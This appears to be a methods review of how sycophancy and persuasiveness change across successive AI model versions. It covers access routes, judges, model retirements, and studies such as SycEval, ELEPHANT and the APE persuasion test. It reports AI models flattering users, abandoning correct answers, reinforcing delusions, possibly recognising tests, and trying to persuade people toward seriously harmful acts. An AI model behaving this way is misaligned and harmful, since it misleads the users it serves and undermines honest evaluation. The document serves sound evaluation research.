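Most researchers test models through the API because it is cheap and easy to automate. Most of the public uses a website or app, where the developer may add a system prompt, safety filters, memory, or a router that passes some conversations to a different model. OpenAI says its chat endpoints lead to the models used in ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o's average score for negative behavior was 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 in the chat interface. The model also suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the chat interface.

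The access route also affects the apparent trend. Between ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, negative behavior fell by a factor of 6.5 through the API but by a factor of 3.3 in the chat interface. A researcher who measured the old version through one route and the new version through the other would badly misjudge the size of the improvement. The gap between routes also varied by trait. For ChatGPT-4o, delusion reinforcement was 6.59 through the API and 3.57 in the chat interface, while sycophancy was 1.98 and 1.66, a difference well within the margin of error for 14 conversations.

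A much larger comparison found that the gap can run the other way. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, collected 57,000 answers from four models to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Social sycophancy here means protecting the user's self-image when criticism would be warranted. The researchers measured whether a model validated the poster, softened its criticism, accepted the poster's framing, or sided with both parties when each told the story. Pooled over these four measures, the rates were:

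| Model | Chat interface | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

DeepSeek's rate was lower in the chat interface only because it sided with both parties in 43.0% of conflicts there, compared with 82.3% through the API. Like the other three models, it softened its criticism more in the chat interface. Klem and Peters could not tell which feature of the products caused the differences. Because the gap varies in size and direction between models and between measures, researchers can't convert API scores into chat scores by adding a constant.

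The chat interface is better for studying selection by users, since it is what users in an A/B test experience, while the API is better for finding out whether the model itself changed. A reasonable compromise is to run the full test through the API and a smaller sample of the same prompts in the chat interface for every release, always in fresh conversations with memory turned off. Klem and Peters have released a browser-automation tool, SycoUI, that makes the chat interface tests less laborious.

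### System prompt, temperature and reasoning effort

Chat interfaces come with a system prompt that the developer can edit at any time. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt. A chat series that spanned this date could show a jump in warmth or agreement even if the network stayed the same. If chat scores shift on a particular date while API scores for the same snapshot stay level, the cause is probably in the product surrounding the model. In API tests, researchers can choose the system prompt, and they should use the same one for every version or none at all.

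Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next token. Researchers have often set it to zero to make answers more repeatable, though some variation remains. That option is disappearing. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API. A long series run at temperature zero can't include these models. If researchers switch to the default setting for only the newest version, they can't separate the effect of the switch from the effect of the release.

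Researchers can fix this by running several older models at both settings while those models are still available. The difference may be small. Klem and Peters repeated their analysis with API answers at temperature zero for the three models that allowed it, and reached the same conclusions about statistical significance in all 12 comparisons.

Reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, is harder to hold constant. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT because users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the "Extended" setting by accident and didn't restore it until February 4. A researcher who tested the model that January would have measured it with less thinking time under the same label. OpenAI warns that thinking time is "not directly comparable across different models", so choosing "medium" for every version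 doesn't guarantee equal effort.

GPT-6 Astra also has no option to turn reasoning off, so its results are not directly comparable with those of models tested without reasoning. It is safest to test each version both at its default setting, since that is what most users get, and at the setting closest to the rest of the series. Recording how many reasoning tokens each answer used lets readers check whether a jump in the trait coincided with a jump in reasoning effort. Klem and Peters matched the settings where they could, but found no way to control reasoning effort for ChatGPT.

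### Repeats and prompts

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some disagreement between versions is noise. Researchers can measure this noise by running the same version twice. When Chen and colleagues gave an opinion survey to GPT-3.5, 27% of its answers changed between the March and June snapshots. Running the March snapshot twice changed 2.8% of answers, and running the June snapshot twice changed 7.0%, so most of the change between snapshots was not noise.

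Their prime-number test drew the opposite complaint. In *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user objected that one run per number was not enough and suggested 20, with credit only if the model was right in at least 15.

Repeating each prompt matters less when results are averaged over many prompts. Klem and Peters submitted each prompt to the chat interfaces three times. On the three measures scored by a judge, all three answers received the same label in only 75.8% of cases. Yet when they analyzed each round separately, 15 of their 16 conclusions stayed the same, because the fluctuations largely canceled out over 1,000 prompts. With only 14 conversations per condition, as in Kirgis and colleagues' audit, one unusual conversation affects the average far more. The number of prompts and repeats needed for adequate statistical power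 depends on the size of the change a researcher wants to detect.

Wording is a separate source of error, and repeating the same prompt won't remove it. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity among three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a score may reflect the model or only an artifact of the prompt. Testing each item in several wordings helps distinguish the two. If sycophancy rises under one wording and stays level under four others, the model has probably changed how it responds to that wording.

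A series needs fixed prompts so that every version faces the same test, but those prompts can become contaminated if they are public and a developer trains on them, deliberately or not. Scores then improve on those prompts without much change elsewhere. To detect this, a researcher can write a large pool of prompts and randomly divide it into a fixed set and an unpublished held-out set. If the rate of sycophancy falls from 30% to 10% on the fixed set but only from 30% to 25% on the held-out set, most of the apparent improvement is limited to familiar prompts. A model that recognizes a well-known test (evaluation awareness) could produce the same gap. Sending held-out prompts to a commercial API also exposes them to the developer, so researchers would do well to replace some of them from the pool for each new version.

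### Replacing the judge

With automatic scoring, a change in style can look like a change in the trait. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10% because the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the scoring system could not run. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70% between the two versions.

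Another problem with judge models is that people may not agree on what the judge should find. In the audit of ChatGPT, the two human graders agreed fairly well on when the model suggested outside help, with a correlation of 0.68. For sycophancy, their correlation was only 0.21, and the GPT-5 judge agreed with each of them better than they did with each other. The main results were the same with any of the graders, but comparing similar versions would need a clearer definition of sycophancy. Before trusting a judge, researchers should check it against human graders separately for each trait.

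Developers also retire the models that studies use as judges. On December 11, 2026, OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot that Kirgis and colleagues used as a judge, and on January 14, 2027, it will shut down the GPT-4o snapshot that Klem and Peters used. Anyone who extends either study after its judge is shut down will need a new one, which may be stricter or more lenient.

The solution is to have both judges score a shared set of saved answers while the old one still works. Suppose the set contains 400 answers from many versions, and the old judge marks 120 of them as sycophantic. The new judge marks 108 of those 120, or 90%, and also 42 of the other 280, or 15%. If the old judge would find a sycophancy rate of p in some version, the new judge should find:

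new rate = 0.90 × p + 0.15 × (1 − p) = 0.15 + 0.75 × p

Now suppose the previous version scored 24% with the old judge, and the latest version scores 30% with the new one. Solving the equation for a new rate of 30% gives p = 20%, so sycophancy fell by 4 points on the old judge's scale, even though the raw scores rose by 6 points.

This conversion assumes that the two judges disagree at the same rates on the latest version's answers as on the older ones. The rates might differ if, for instance, the new judge favors the style of its own developer's models. The shared set should therefore include answers from the latest version, and the researcher should check whether the rates of disagreement vary from version to version. The conversion also adds uncertainty, because dividing by 0.75 enlarges any sampling error in the new score by a third, and the estimates of 90% and 15% are themselves uncertain.

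If researchers have kept every answer, they can avoid most of this by having the new judge score the whole archive again. They can then use linking to check whether the old conclusions still hold. Answers with human labels help them decide which judge is right when the two disagree. Researchers can also use a judge with downloadable weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which no company can withdraw once they have a copy. The same precaution applies to a model that plays the user.

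### When old versions are retired

The versions under study are also available only for a limited time. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, about 14 months after its snapshot date. The company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants such as chat models, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. These notice periods are not fully dependable, since OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4o only three months ahead.

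Chat versions can disappear much sooner. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but remained available through the API. For most of its last year, researchers could still test the underlying model, but not as the public had used it. They can't reconstruct a series of chat versions afterwards, so they have to collect it as the versions appear.

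Neither company promises to keep every old model available. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its public models. It also acknowledges that retiring models takes away researchers' access to ones they need for comparative studies. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but until then outsiders cannot use the preserved weights.

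Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still use Claude Opus 3 after its retirement in January 2026, and that others can request access through the API. Anthropic has made no such commitment for its other models, because the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number it serves. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date. This might suit a well-funded laboratory, but few academic researchers could plan a long series of versions around it.

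When a new version appears, researchers should test it in the same week as its predecessor and at least one older reference version, using the same prompts and judge. If the reference version's score has changed since the last round, the test has probably changed. Once the older versions are no longer available, researchers will have only the saved answers and scores, and the usefulness of the scores will depend on the notes kept with them.

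### What to record for every run

At a minimum, the record of a run should contain the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact name requested, name returned by the server, product tier and presumed predecessor |
| Date | Date and time of each request, and any updates the developer announced around then |
| Access | API or chat interface, API version, account type and any intermediary service |
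| Instructions | Full system prompt, or a note that a hidden one applied; whether memory, search and other tools were on |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and length limit, including any left at the default; reasoning tokens used |
| Prompts | Exact text of every turn, whether the item was fixed, held-out or a control, and the model that played the user |
| Repeats | Runs per prompt, failed requests and the rule for rerunning them |
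| Answers | Complete, unedited text, including refusals and error messages |
| Scoring | Judge's snapshot and settings, its full instructions, the score of each answer and any human labels |
| Links | Reference version's scores from the same week, and shared answers scored by both old and new judges |

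## Sycophancy across versions

Several research groups have scored sycophancy in successive models. None of their series shows a steady rise up to 2026, and the largest shows no trend in either direction since 2024. But the groups measured different behaviors, and a new version can improve on one while getting worse on another.

### What a sycophancy score measures

The most common method tests whether a model gives up a correct answer. The model answers a question, the user objects, and researchers count how often the answer changes. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to mathematics and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. The model ended up with a wrong answer in 14.66% of cases and moved to a correct one in 43.52%, so about three-quarters of the reported sycophancy consists of corrections. A later version that makes fewer mistakes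 has fewer to correct, so its sycophancy rate could fall even if it abandoned correct answers as often as before.

Other researchers score how a model responds to a user's conduct. ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, uses open-ended requests for advice to measure social sycophancy, the face-saving behavior that Klem and Peters also studied. This includes endorsing conduct that other people judged to be wrong. To measure flattery, researchers usually have a judge model rate an answer on a scale from very critical to very flattering. A newer measure is the share of a model's arguments that support what the user already favors. If a user leans toward taking a job, and the model gives three reasons to take it and one reason not to, the share is 75%. This measure detects one-sided advice that contains no praise or false statements.

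The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Of the three models in SycEval, Gemini was the most sycophantic, at 62.47%, and ChatGPT the least, at 56.71%, but ELEPHANT ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. Klem and Peters point out that SycEval mostly captures explicit agreement with a user's factual position, while ELEPHANT captures implicit behavior directed at the person. Switching benchmarks between versions could therefore make Gemini's sycophancy appear to change even if its behavior stayed the same.

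A model's tendency to yield to one kind of pushback may not predict whether it yields to another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models for verdicts on 240 short moral stories, added one line from the user, and asked again. Some lines stated the opposite opinion, and others disputed the verdict without offering an alternative. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which each model changed its verdict when the line was missing. Models that yielded to one opinion line tended to yield to the others (an average rank correlation of 0.82), and the same was true of the polite disputes (0.88). The correlation between yielding to opinions and yielding to disputes was −0.01.

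From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, measured sycophancy rose sharply when the pressure was a contrary opinion and fell sharply when it was a dispute. Sonnet 5 came out in June 2026, four months after Sonnet 4.6, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of AI-written code. A fairly confident contrary opinion made Sonnet 4.6 change its verdict 2.9 percentage points more often than it did without pressure. For Sonnet 5, the increase was 25.5 points. With a mildly worded dispute, the increase was 15.2 points for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.0 points for Sonnet 5.

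A model's overall rate of sycophancy also depends on how many questions it answers inconsistently. Huang and Zhang found that a contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own repeated answers were divided than on stories where they all agreed. Suppose such an opinion changes a model's verdict 45% of the time on divided stories and 5% of the time on the others. If the old version's answers are divided on 60 of the 240 stories, its overall rate is 15%. If the new version's answers are divided on only 24, its overall rate is 9%, although the rate for each kind of story hasn't changed. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a change in how the model responds to contrary opinions by reporting the two kinds separately.

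A lower sycophancy score can also be a sign of stubbornness. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position endorsed by the user with how often they adopt one endorsed by a source described as reliable. The two rates were positively correlated across models, so the models that deferred least to users also tended to be the least responsive to good information. Control items in which the model should change its mind would reveal this stubbornness.

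### How far researchers agree on the term

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reviewed 70 papers published since 2023. It sorted sycophantic behaviors by whether the model was responding to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether the model did so openly or by implication. Forty-four papers covered open agreement with a checkable false claim, and 12 covered open praise of the user's character or abilities. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for feedback.

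They also surveyed 106 experts, 47 of whom had written papers in the review. Almost all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. Each expert rated 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, which means differences between the behaviors explained only about 18% of the variation in individual ratings. The average over all 106 experts had a reliability of 0.96, so the group ranks the behaviors consistently even though any two experts may disagree.

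Experts gave the highest rating to giving up a correct answer under pushback. They also considered biased framing of an issue sycophantic, whether the model took the user's side openly (average rating 1.13) or by implication (1.20). They were less willing to apply the word to subtle treatment of the person. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but language that conveys deference scored 0.21, close to neutral. Most experts would probably accept a rise in capitulation or praise as a rise in sycophancy, but many would dispute the label if models had only become more deferential in tone.

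### The 102-model survey

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report the largest series in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which also studies what users prefer. They took 30 decision problems, such as how much money to share with a stranger or how much to invest in a fund, and wrote two opening messages for each, from users who leaned in opposite directions. They sent these 60 messages, with the same system prompt, to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer chatbots of September 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 then checked each first reply against a list of arguments for and against the user's leaning.

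Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, agreed with users more than it disagreed, and flattered them more than it criticized them. The first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024, the share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend (−0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.766). The ratings for agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

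The measure could have detected a rise in sycophancy, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 both became more sycophantic than any of the 102 models when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed them to make users feel confident in their leanings. Reasoning effort is unlikely to have distorted the trend, since raising it from the lowest to the highest setting in three models changed their scores by only a few points, in no consistent direction.

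Four research assistants checked the judge on 160 conversations from the experiment. The judge agreed with a human rater 79.0% of the time on whether the chatbot had raised a given argument, while two humans agreed with each other 72.9% of the time. The judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.45 for flattery and only 0.30 for agreement. The evidence for a flat trend is therefore stronger for supporting arguments than for agreement.

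Two features of the scoring could hide a modest change. First, the judge found no arguments on either side in 26.9% of replies, and Conlon and Schwardmann scored these replies as 50%. This makes models look more alike than they are. For example, a model that leans 70% toward the user whenever it gives arguments would score about 65% if it left them out that often. Second, the judge changed near the end of the series, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the retired Claude Sonnet 4 for models added after April 2026. If the new judge is stricter, it could cancel out a recent rise in sycophancy scores.

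The short replies are less of a worry. The system prompt asked for about two sentences, which leaves little space for either flattery or balance. Without that instruction, replies from the two models in the experiment grew from 40 to 84 words, but the share of supporting arguments fell only from 64.3% to 62.3%.

The survey covers the whole market, so its flat average could hide a rise at one developer and a fall at another. It gives a little-used model the same weight as the default version of ChatGPT. It also uses one system prompt for every model, so it misses changes that companies make through their own prompts. The decisions in the survey are mostly impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a user's identity is at stake.

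### Three generations of Gemini

Comparing models from one developer can show changes that a market average hides. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested eight Gemini models from three generations on 350 prompts designed to invite sycophancy, including false premises, requests for help with unethical plans, and demands for praise. Each model answered the prompts with no special instructions (the control), with a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and with a long procedure for checking claims. A judge model, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, scored the 8,830 responses, which included some repeats, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

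| Generation | Mean score, control condition | Flash model's score on demands for praise | Demands for praise that models challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.77 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.64 | 3.66 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.0 | 2.01 | 2.64 | 63% |

Sycophancy rose by 0.74 points in Gemini 2.5 and then fell most of the way back. The change was clearest when users demanded praise. When prompts contained false assumptions about the world, the share of responses that challenged the user hardly changed between generations. The mix of model sizes doesn't explain the rise and fall. Gemini 2.0 had no Pro model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model in the study, but the smaller Flash model showed the same pattern on demands for praise.

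Keough collected all the responses between October 2025 and January 2026, which removes some of the problems of comparing scores from different years. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, is a more serious concern because it was also one of the eight models tested and received the lowest average score. Keough had DeepSeek V3 score a sample as a check, and the two judges agreed on 93.3% of 582 pass/fail verdicts. In the batch that covered all three generations, the Gemini judge was stricter than DeepSeek by 0.56, 0.50 and 0.51 points, so it showed no sign of favoring its own generation. However, the scoring software could switch to another Gemini model when it reached a usage limit, and Keough kept no record of which judge scored which response.

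The comparison between the judge and human raters is weak. Keough and four other people, three of them family members, rated 73 responses. The judge's pass/fail verdicts matched theirs well, but its sycophancy scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with theirs.

The same 350 prompts were also used for every model, so the 8,830 responses carry only about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. This makes Keough's published confidence intervals about 2.3 times too narrow. After correction, the interval for the rise in Gemini 2.5 is roughly 0.5 to 1.0 points, still well above zero. The difference between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0, averaged over all three sets of instructions, was not statistically significant.

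Pass/fail scoring would have missed much of the sycophancy. Keough's judge passed a response if the model declined or redirected the request and failed it if the model complied. It passed 94% of the 1,760 responses with a moderate sycophancy score of about 3. In one case, a user claimed to have invented a color called "Blellow" and asked the model to call it a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci. The response scored 5 for sycophancy but still passed because the request was harmless. Three other judge models showed a similar gap between their verdicts and their sycophancy scores. A developer that tracked only refusals could report a stable pass rate while flattery increased.

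Keough added a short system prompt instructing the model to put truth first. This reduced the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, a larger change than any between generations.

### Where the series agree

The best-documented decline is from GPT-4o to GPT-5. OpenAI reported a large drop on its own test, and Kirgis and colleagues found less sycophancy in GPT-5 when they used the chat interface. But GPT-4o may have been unusually sycophantic after its early 2025 updates, making it a high starting point for the comparison. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5 remains substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic both say their newer models are less sycophantic, but that independent researchers still need to establish whether this is true and for which behaviors.

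For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) obtained transcripts of delusional conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They gave models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families each conversation up to a certain point and scored the next reply. Some harmful behaviors were less common in newer and larger models, but no category of behavior improved steadily across all the families.

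Every model in *DelusionEval* did better than the chatbots in the original transcripts. Even GPT-4o, which produced most of those transcripts, did much better when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen the conversations because they went badly, and a fresh attempt at an unusually bad conversation will tend to go better even with the same model. The original product may also have had memory or a system prompt that the rerun lacked. A fair measure of progress would therefore compare newer models with the rerun of GPT-4o.

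Scores on Spiral-Bench, a similar test in which a model talks with a simulated, suggestible user for 20 turns, seem to depend heavily on the developer. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reported safety scores above 86 for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 but 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528, all three from 2025. A time series that added DeepSeek's models halfway through would show a sudden drop in safety, even if no developer's models had become worse.

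Together, the series suggest that sycophancy was somewhat lower in the earliest chat models and that its average level has been roughly flat since 2024. Individual developers' models have moved above and below that level. Gemini became more sycophantic and then recovered, and ChatGPT became less sycophantic between GPT-4o and GPT-5. There is less evidence about long conversations because most tests use one message or a short exchange. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

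### Has flattery given way to subtler forms?

Developers might have removed obvious flattery and left less visible forms in place. Ye and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Developers now train models to resist open factual pushback, but that training may not affect how models handle a user's feelings or frame a personal dispute, where incentives may favor sycophancy. The contrast between OpenAI's test and ELEPHANT fits this account but doesn't establish a shift, because a high ELEPHANT score for GPT-5 could mean the subtler behaviors had stayed the same or fallen more slowly than flattery.

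The 102-model survey is a more direct test because it measured open flattery and one-sided selection of arguments in the same replies. If one-sided selection had replaced flattery, flattery should have fallen while the share of supporting arguments rose, but neither has changed significantly since 2024. Keough's results don't show a replacement either, since flattery and the overall sycophancy score both fell between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0. Keough even suggests that hedged answers, which decline a request while validating the user, are becoming rarer, but infers this from a growing correlation between sycophancy and untruthfulness, which were both scored by the same judge.

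The two Claude Sonnet versions exchanged one form of sycophancy for another, but in both forms the model openly changed its verdict. To show that subtle sycophancy had replaced flattery, researchers would need to measure both in every version in a lineage. They have seldom measured the subtlest forms, and can now measure them in retired versions only from saved answers.

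## Persuasiveness across versions

Persuasiveness differs from sycophancy, in which a model adopts the user's opinion instead of changing it. It covers two easily confused quantities: persuasive effect, which is how far a model shifts people's opinions when it tries, and willingness, which is how readily it tries when asked. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind, draws a similar distinction between efficacy and propensity in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*.

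Models have probably become more persuasive since 2023, but the evidence comes from separate trials rather than one long series. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have become less willing to persuade people of clearly harmful things, while Google's have become more willing in some releases and less willing in others.

A trial that ignores a model's willingness to persuade can get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose an old version complies with every request to argue a position and shifts opinions by 8 points on average. A new version declines 40% of requests but shifts opinions by 10 points when it complies. If the declined conversations change nobody's mind, the new version averages 6 points and looks less persuasive, even though its arguments shift opinions more.

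### How researchers measure effect and willingness

Researchers measure a model's persuasive effect with randomized trials. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, then either talk to a model that argues for it or do something else, and then rate the statement again. If the group that talked to the model ends at an average of 60 on a 100-point scale and the control group at 51, the effect is 9 points. Without a control group, researchers would also count as persuasion any changes that come from participants' inattention or their wish to please the researchers.

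Such trials need hundreds of people per version, and substitutes have not worked well. When Anthropic had models judge how persuasive arguments were, their scores did not correlate well with people's. Saved answers are also less useful than for sycophancy. Researchers can show an old written argument to new participants years later, but they can't replay a conversation, because the model has to respond to each person. This limitation matters because *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it.

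Willingness to persuade is much cheaper to measure. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduced the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval (APE), a test from the AI safety organization FAR.AI that needs no human participants. It has 600 fixed topics in six categories, ranging from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories and acts that almost everyone considers seriously harmful. The test instructs the model to persuade a user, played by GPT-4o, who starts out disagreeing. A judge model then labels whether each reply attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

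The judge agreed with human raters on 84% of messages, but on only 77% of those about the most harmful topics. On those topics, five judges put GPT-4o's attempt rate between 56% and 65% for the same conversations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the user instead, the range was 57% to 74%. A change of judge or simulated user could therefore explain a 10-point difference between versions, but not a 50-point difference.

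Every model attempted persuasion on all the harmless topics, so only the other categories can show a change. APE also detects harmful persuasion attempts that ordinary refusal tests miss. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with seriously harmful acts, but tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases.

### Persuasive effect from Claude 1 to GPT-4.5

Anthropic published the first comparison across versions in April 2024. Its researchers had models and people write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on emerging issues, such as the regulation of AI companions. Participants rated each claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Persuasiveness rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus among the larger models, and from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Haiku among the smaller ones. Claude 3 Opus came close to the human writers, and the difference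 was not statistically significant.

Each new generation of Claude was more capable than the last and had a different training recipe, so the comparison could not show why persuasiveness rose. Hackenburg and colleagues took up that question in a much larger study, later published in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers gave all the openly available models the same post-training, so that these models differed only in scale, meaning the amount of computation used in pretraining.

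Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasive effect on a 100-point scale. The increase was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, among models with identical post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, it was only 0.3 points and could have been zero.

The most useful evidence on successive versions comes from two releases of GPT-4o. The August 2024 release moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 release by 11.8. In a head-to-head comparison, the gap was 3.5 points, which is more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the gap to post-training because the two releases were about equal in scale. The newer release was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are thought to be considerably larger.

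The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for the open models but only about 0.6 for the companies' models. Instructing models to use facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, whereas tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

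Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across conditions. However, a larger share of the claims were wrong. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o than for its predecessor. The errors were probably a by-product rather than the cause of the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

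Studies disagree about which kinds of training make models more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) took a small open model through three stages of training and tested the resulting texts on 835 people. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the previous stage. A further stage, which trained the model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments, had no measurable additional effect (0.03). Hackenburg and colleagues had found no significant gain from fine-tuning but a clear one from the reward model.

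The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Participants in the later study read texts rather than holding a conversation. Its preference data came from Anthropic's 2024 experiment, in which only three people rated each argument, so many of the arguments labeled as better may not have been. The researchers also started from an unusual model. They had first trained it on conspiracy websites because it kept refusing to write persuasively, even after other developers had altered it to refuse less.

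In the same study, texts by GPT-4 changed people's views no more than a neutral text did. Other trials have found clear effects for GPT-4 models, so results from trials with different designs do not belong in one series.

### Comparing versions across two trials

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, show how hard it is to link even two trials by the same team. They tested four models in August 2025 and four in November. Three of the November models were newer, but Grok 4 was tested both times. The table shows how many percentage points a conversation added to the share of people who held the chatbot's position on the minimum wage.

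| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 |

Google's model scored slightly lower in November than in August, and Grok 4's score fell by 2 points. A likely reason is that the trial had changed. In August, every chatbot argued against raising the minimum wage, while in November each argued against whatever the participant believed. If the new design lowered every model's score equally, Grok 4 can serve as a reference version. Claude's lead over it grew from 3.2 to 6.0 points and Gemini's from 1.4 to 2.9, while OpenAI's model went from 1.0 points behind to 3.8 ahead.

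All three developers' models then appear to have become more persuasive. But each estimate has a standard error of more than a point, so chance could explain the changes for Claude and Gemini, and possibly the larger one for OpenAI. The later Gemini model is also from a larger tier than the earlier one.

The choice of prompt matters as much as the choice of reference version. Half of the chatbots were simply told to persuade, and the other half were told to use information, the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. On both issues combined (the other was college tuition for illegal immigrants), GPT-5 scored 20.4 points with the plain prompt and 11.0 with the information prompt. Relative to Grok 4, OpenAI's model gained nearly 8 points between the two trials with the plain prompt and almost nothing with the information prompt, so a series that used only the information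 prompt would not have shown the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the information prompt, so the choice of prompt also determines which model ranks first.

Refusals to take a side did not distort these results. In the November trial, the researchers found only one conversation in which a model, Claude, refused.

### The comparison with humans

Comparing models with human persuaders over time is another way to look for a trend. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The earliest studies slightly favored humans, and the combined estimate moved toward zero as newer studies were added.

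Hölbling and colleagues warn that the studies changed along with the models, so the models' apparent catching up with humans may not reflect better models. Later studies more often used conversations, which may suit models better than single messages do. When they accounted for format and subject, the older GPT-3 models came out 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive, relative to humans, than the GPT-4 models.

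That reversal is weak evidence that persuasiveness fell. The analysis fitted six parameters to only 12 results, and the design of the studies makes it almost impossible to separate the effect of the model from that of the format. Every GPT-3 result came from single messages, and every Claude result came from conversations. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. The meta-analysis therefore can neither confirm nor rule out a rise across versions.

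The meta-analysis's search for studies also ended in May 2025. In their August 2025 trial, Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots directly with a campaign video on immigration. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. An earlier study in a similar setting, with an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between chatbots and campaign videos. Together, the two studies are better evidence of a rise in persuasiveness than the meta-analysis, because their settings were much the same.

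### Willingness to persuade on harmful topics

FAR.AI's February 2026 update to its APE results, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues), tested three newer models on the most harmful category, which covers serious violence and abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35%.

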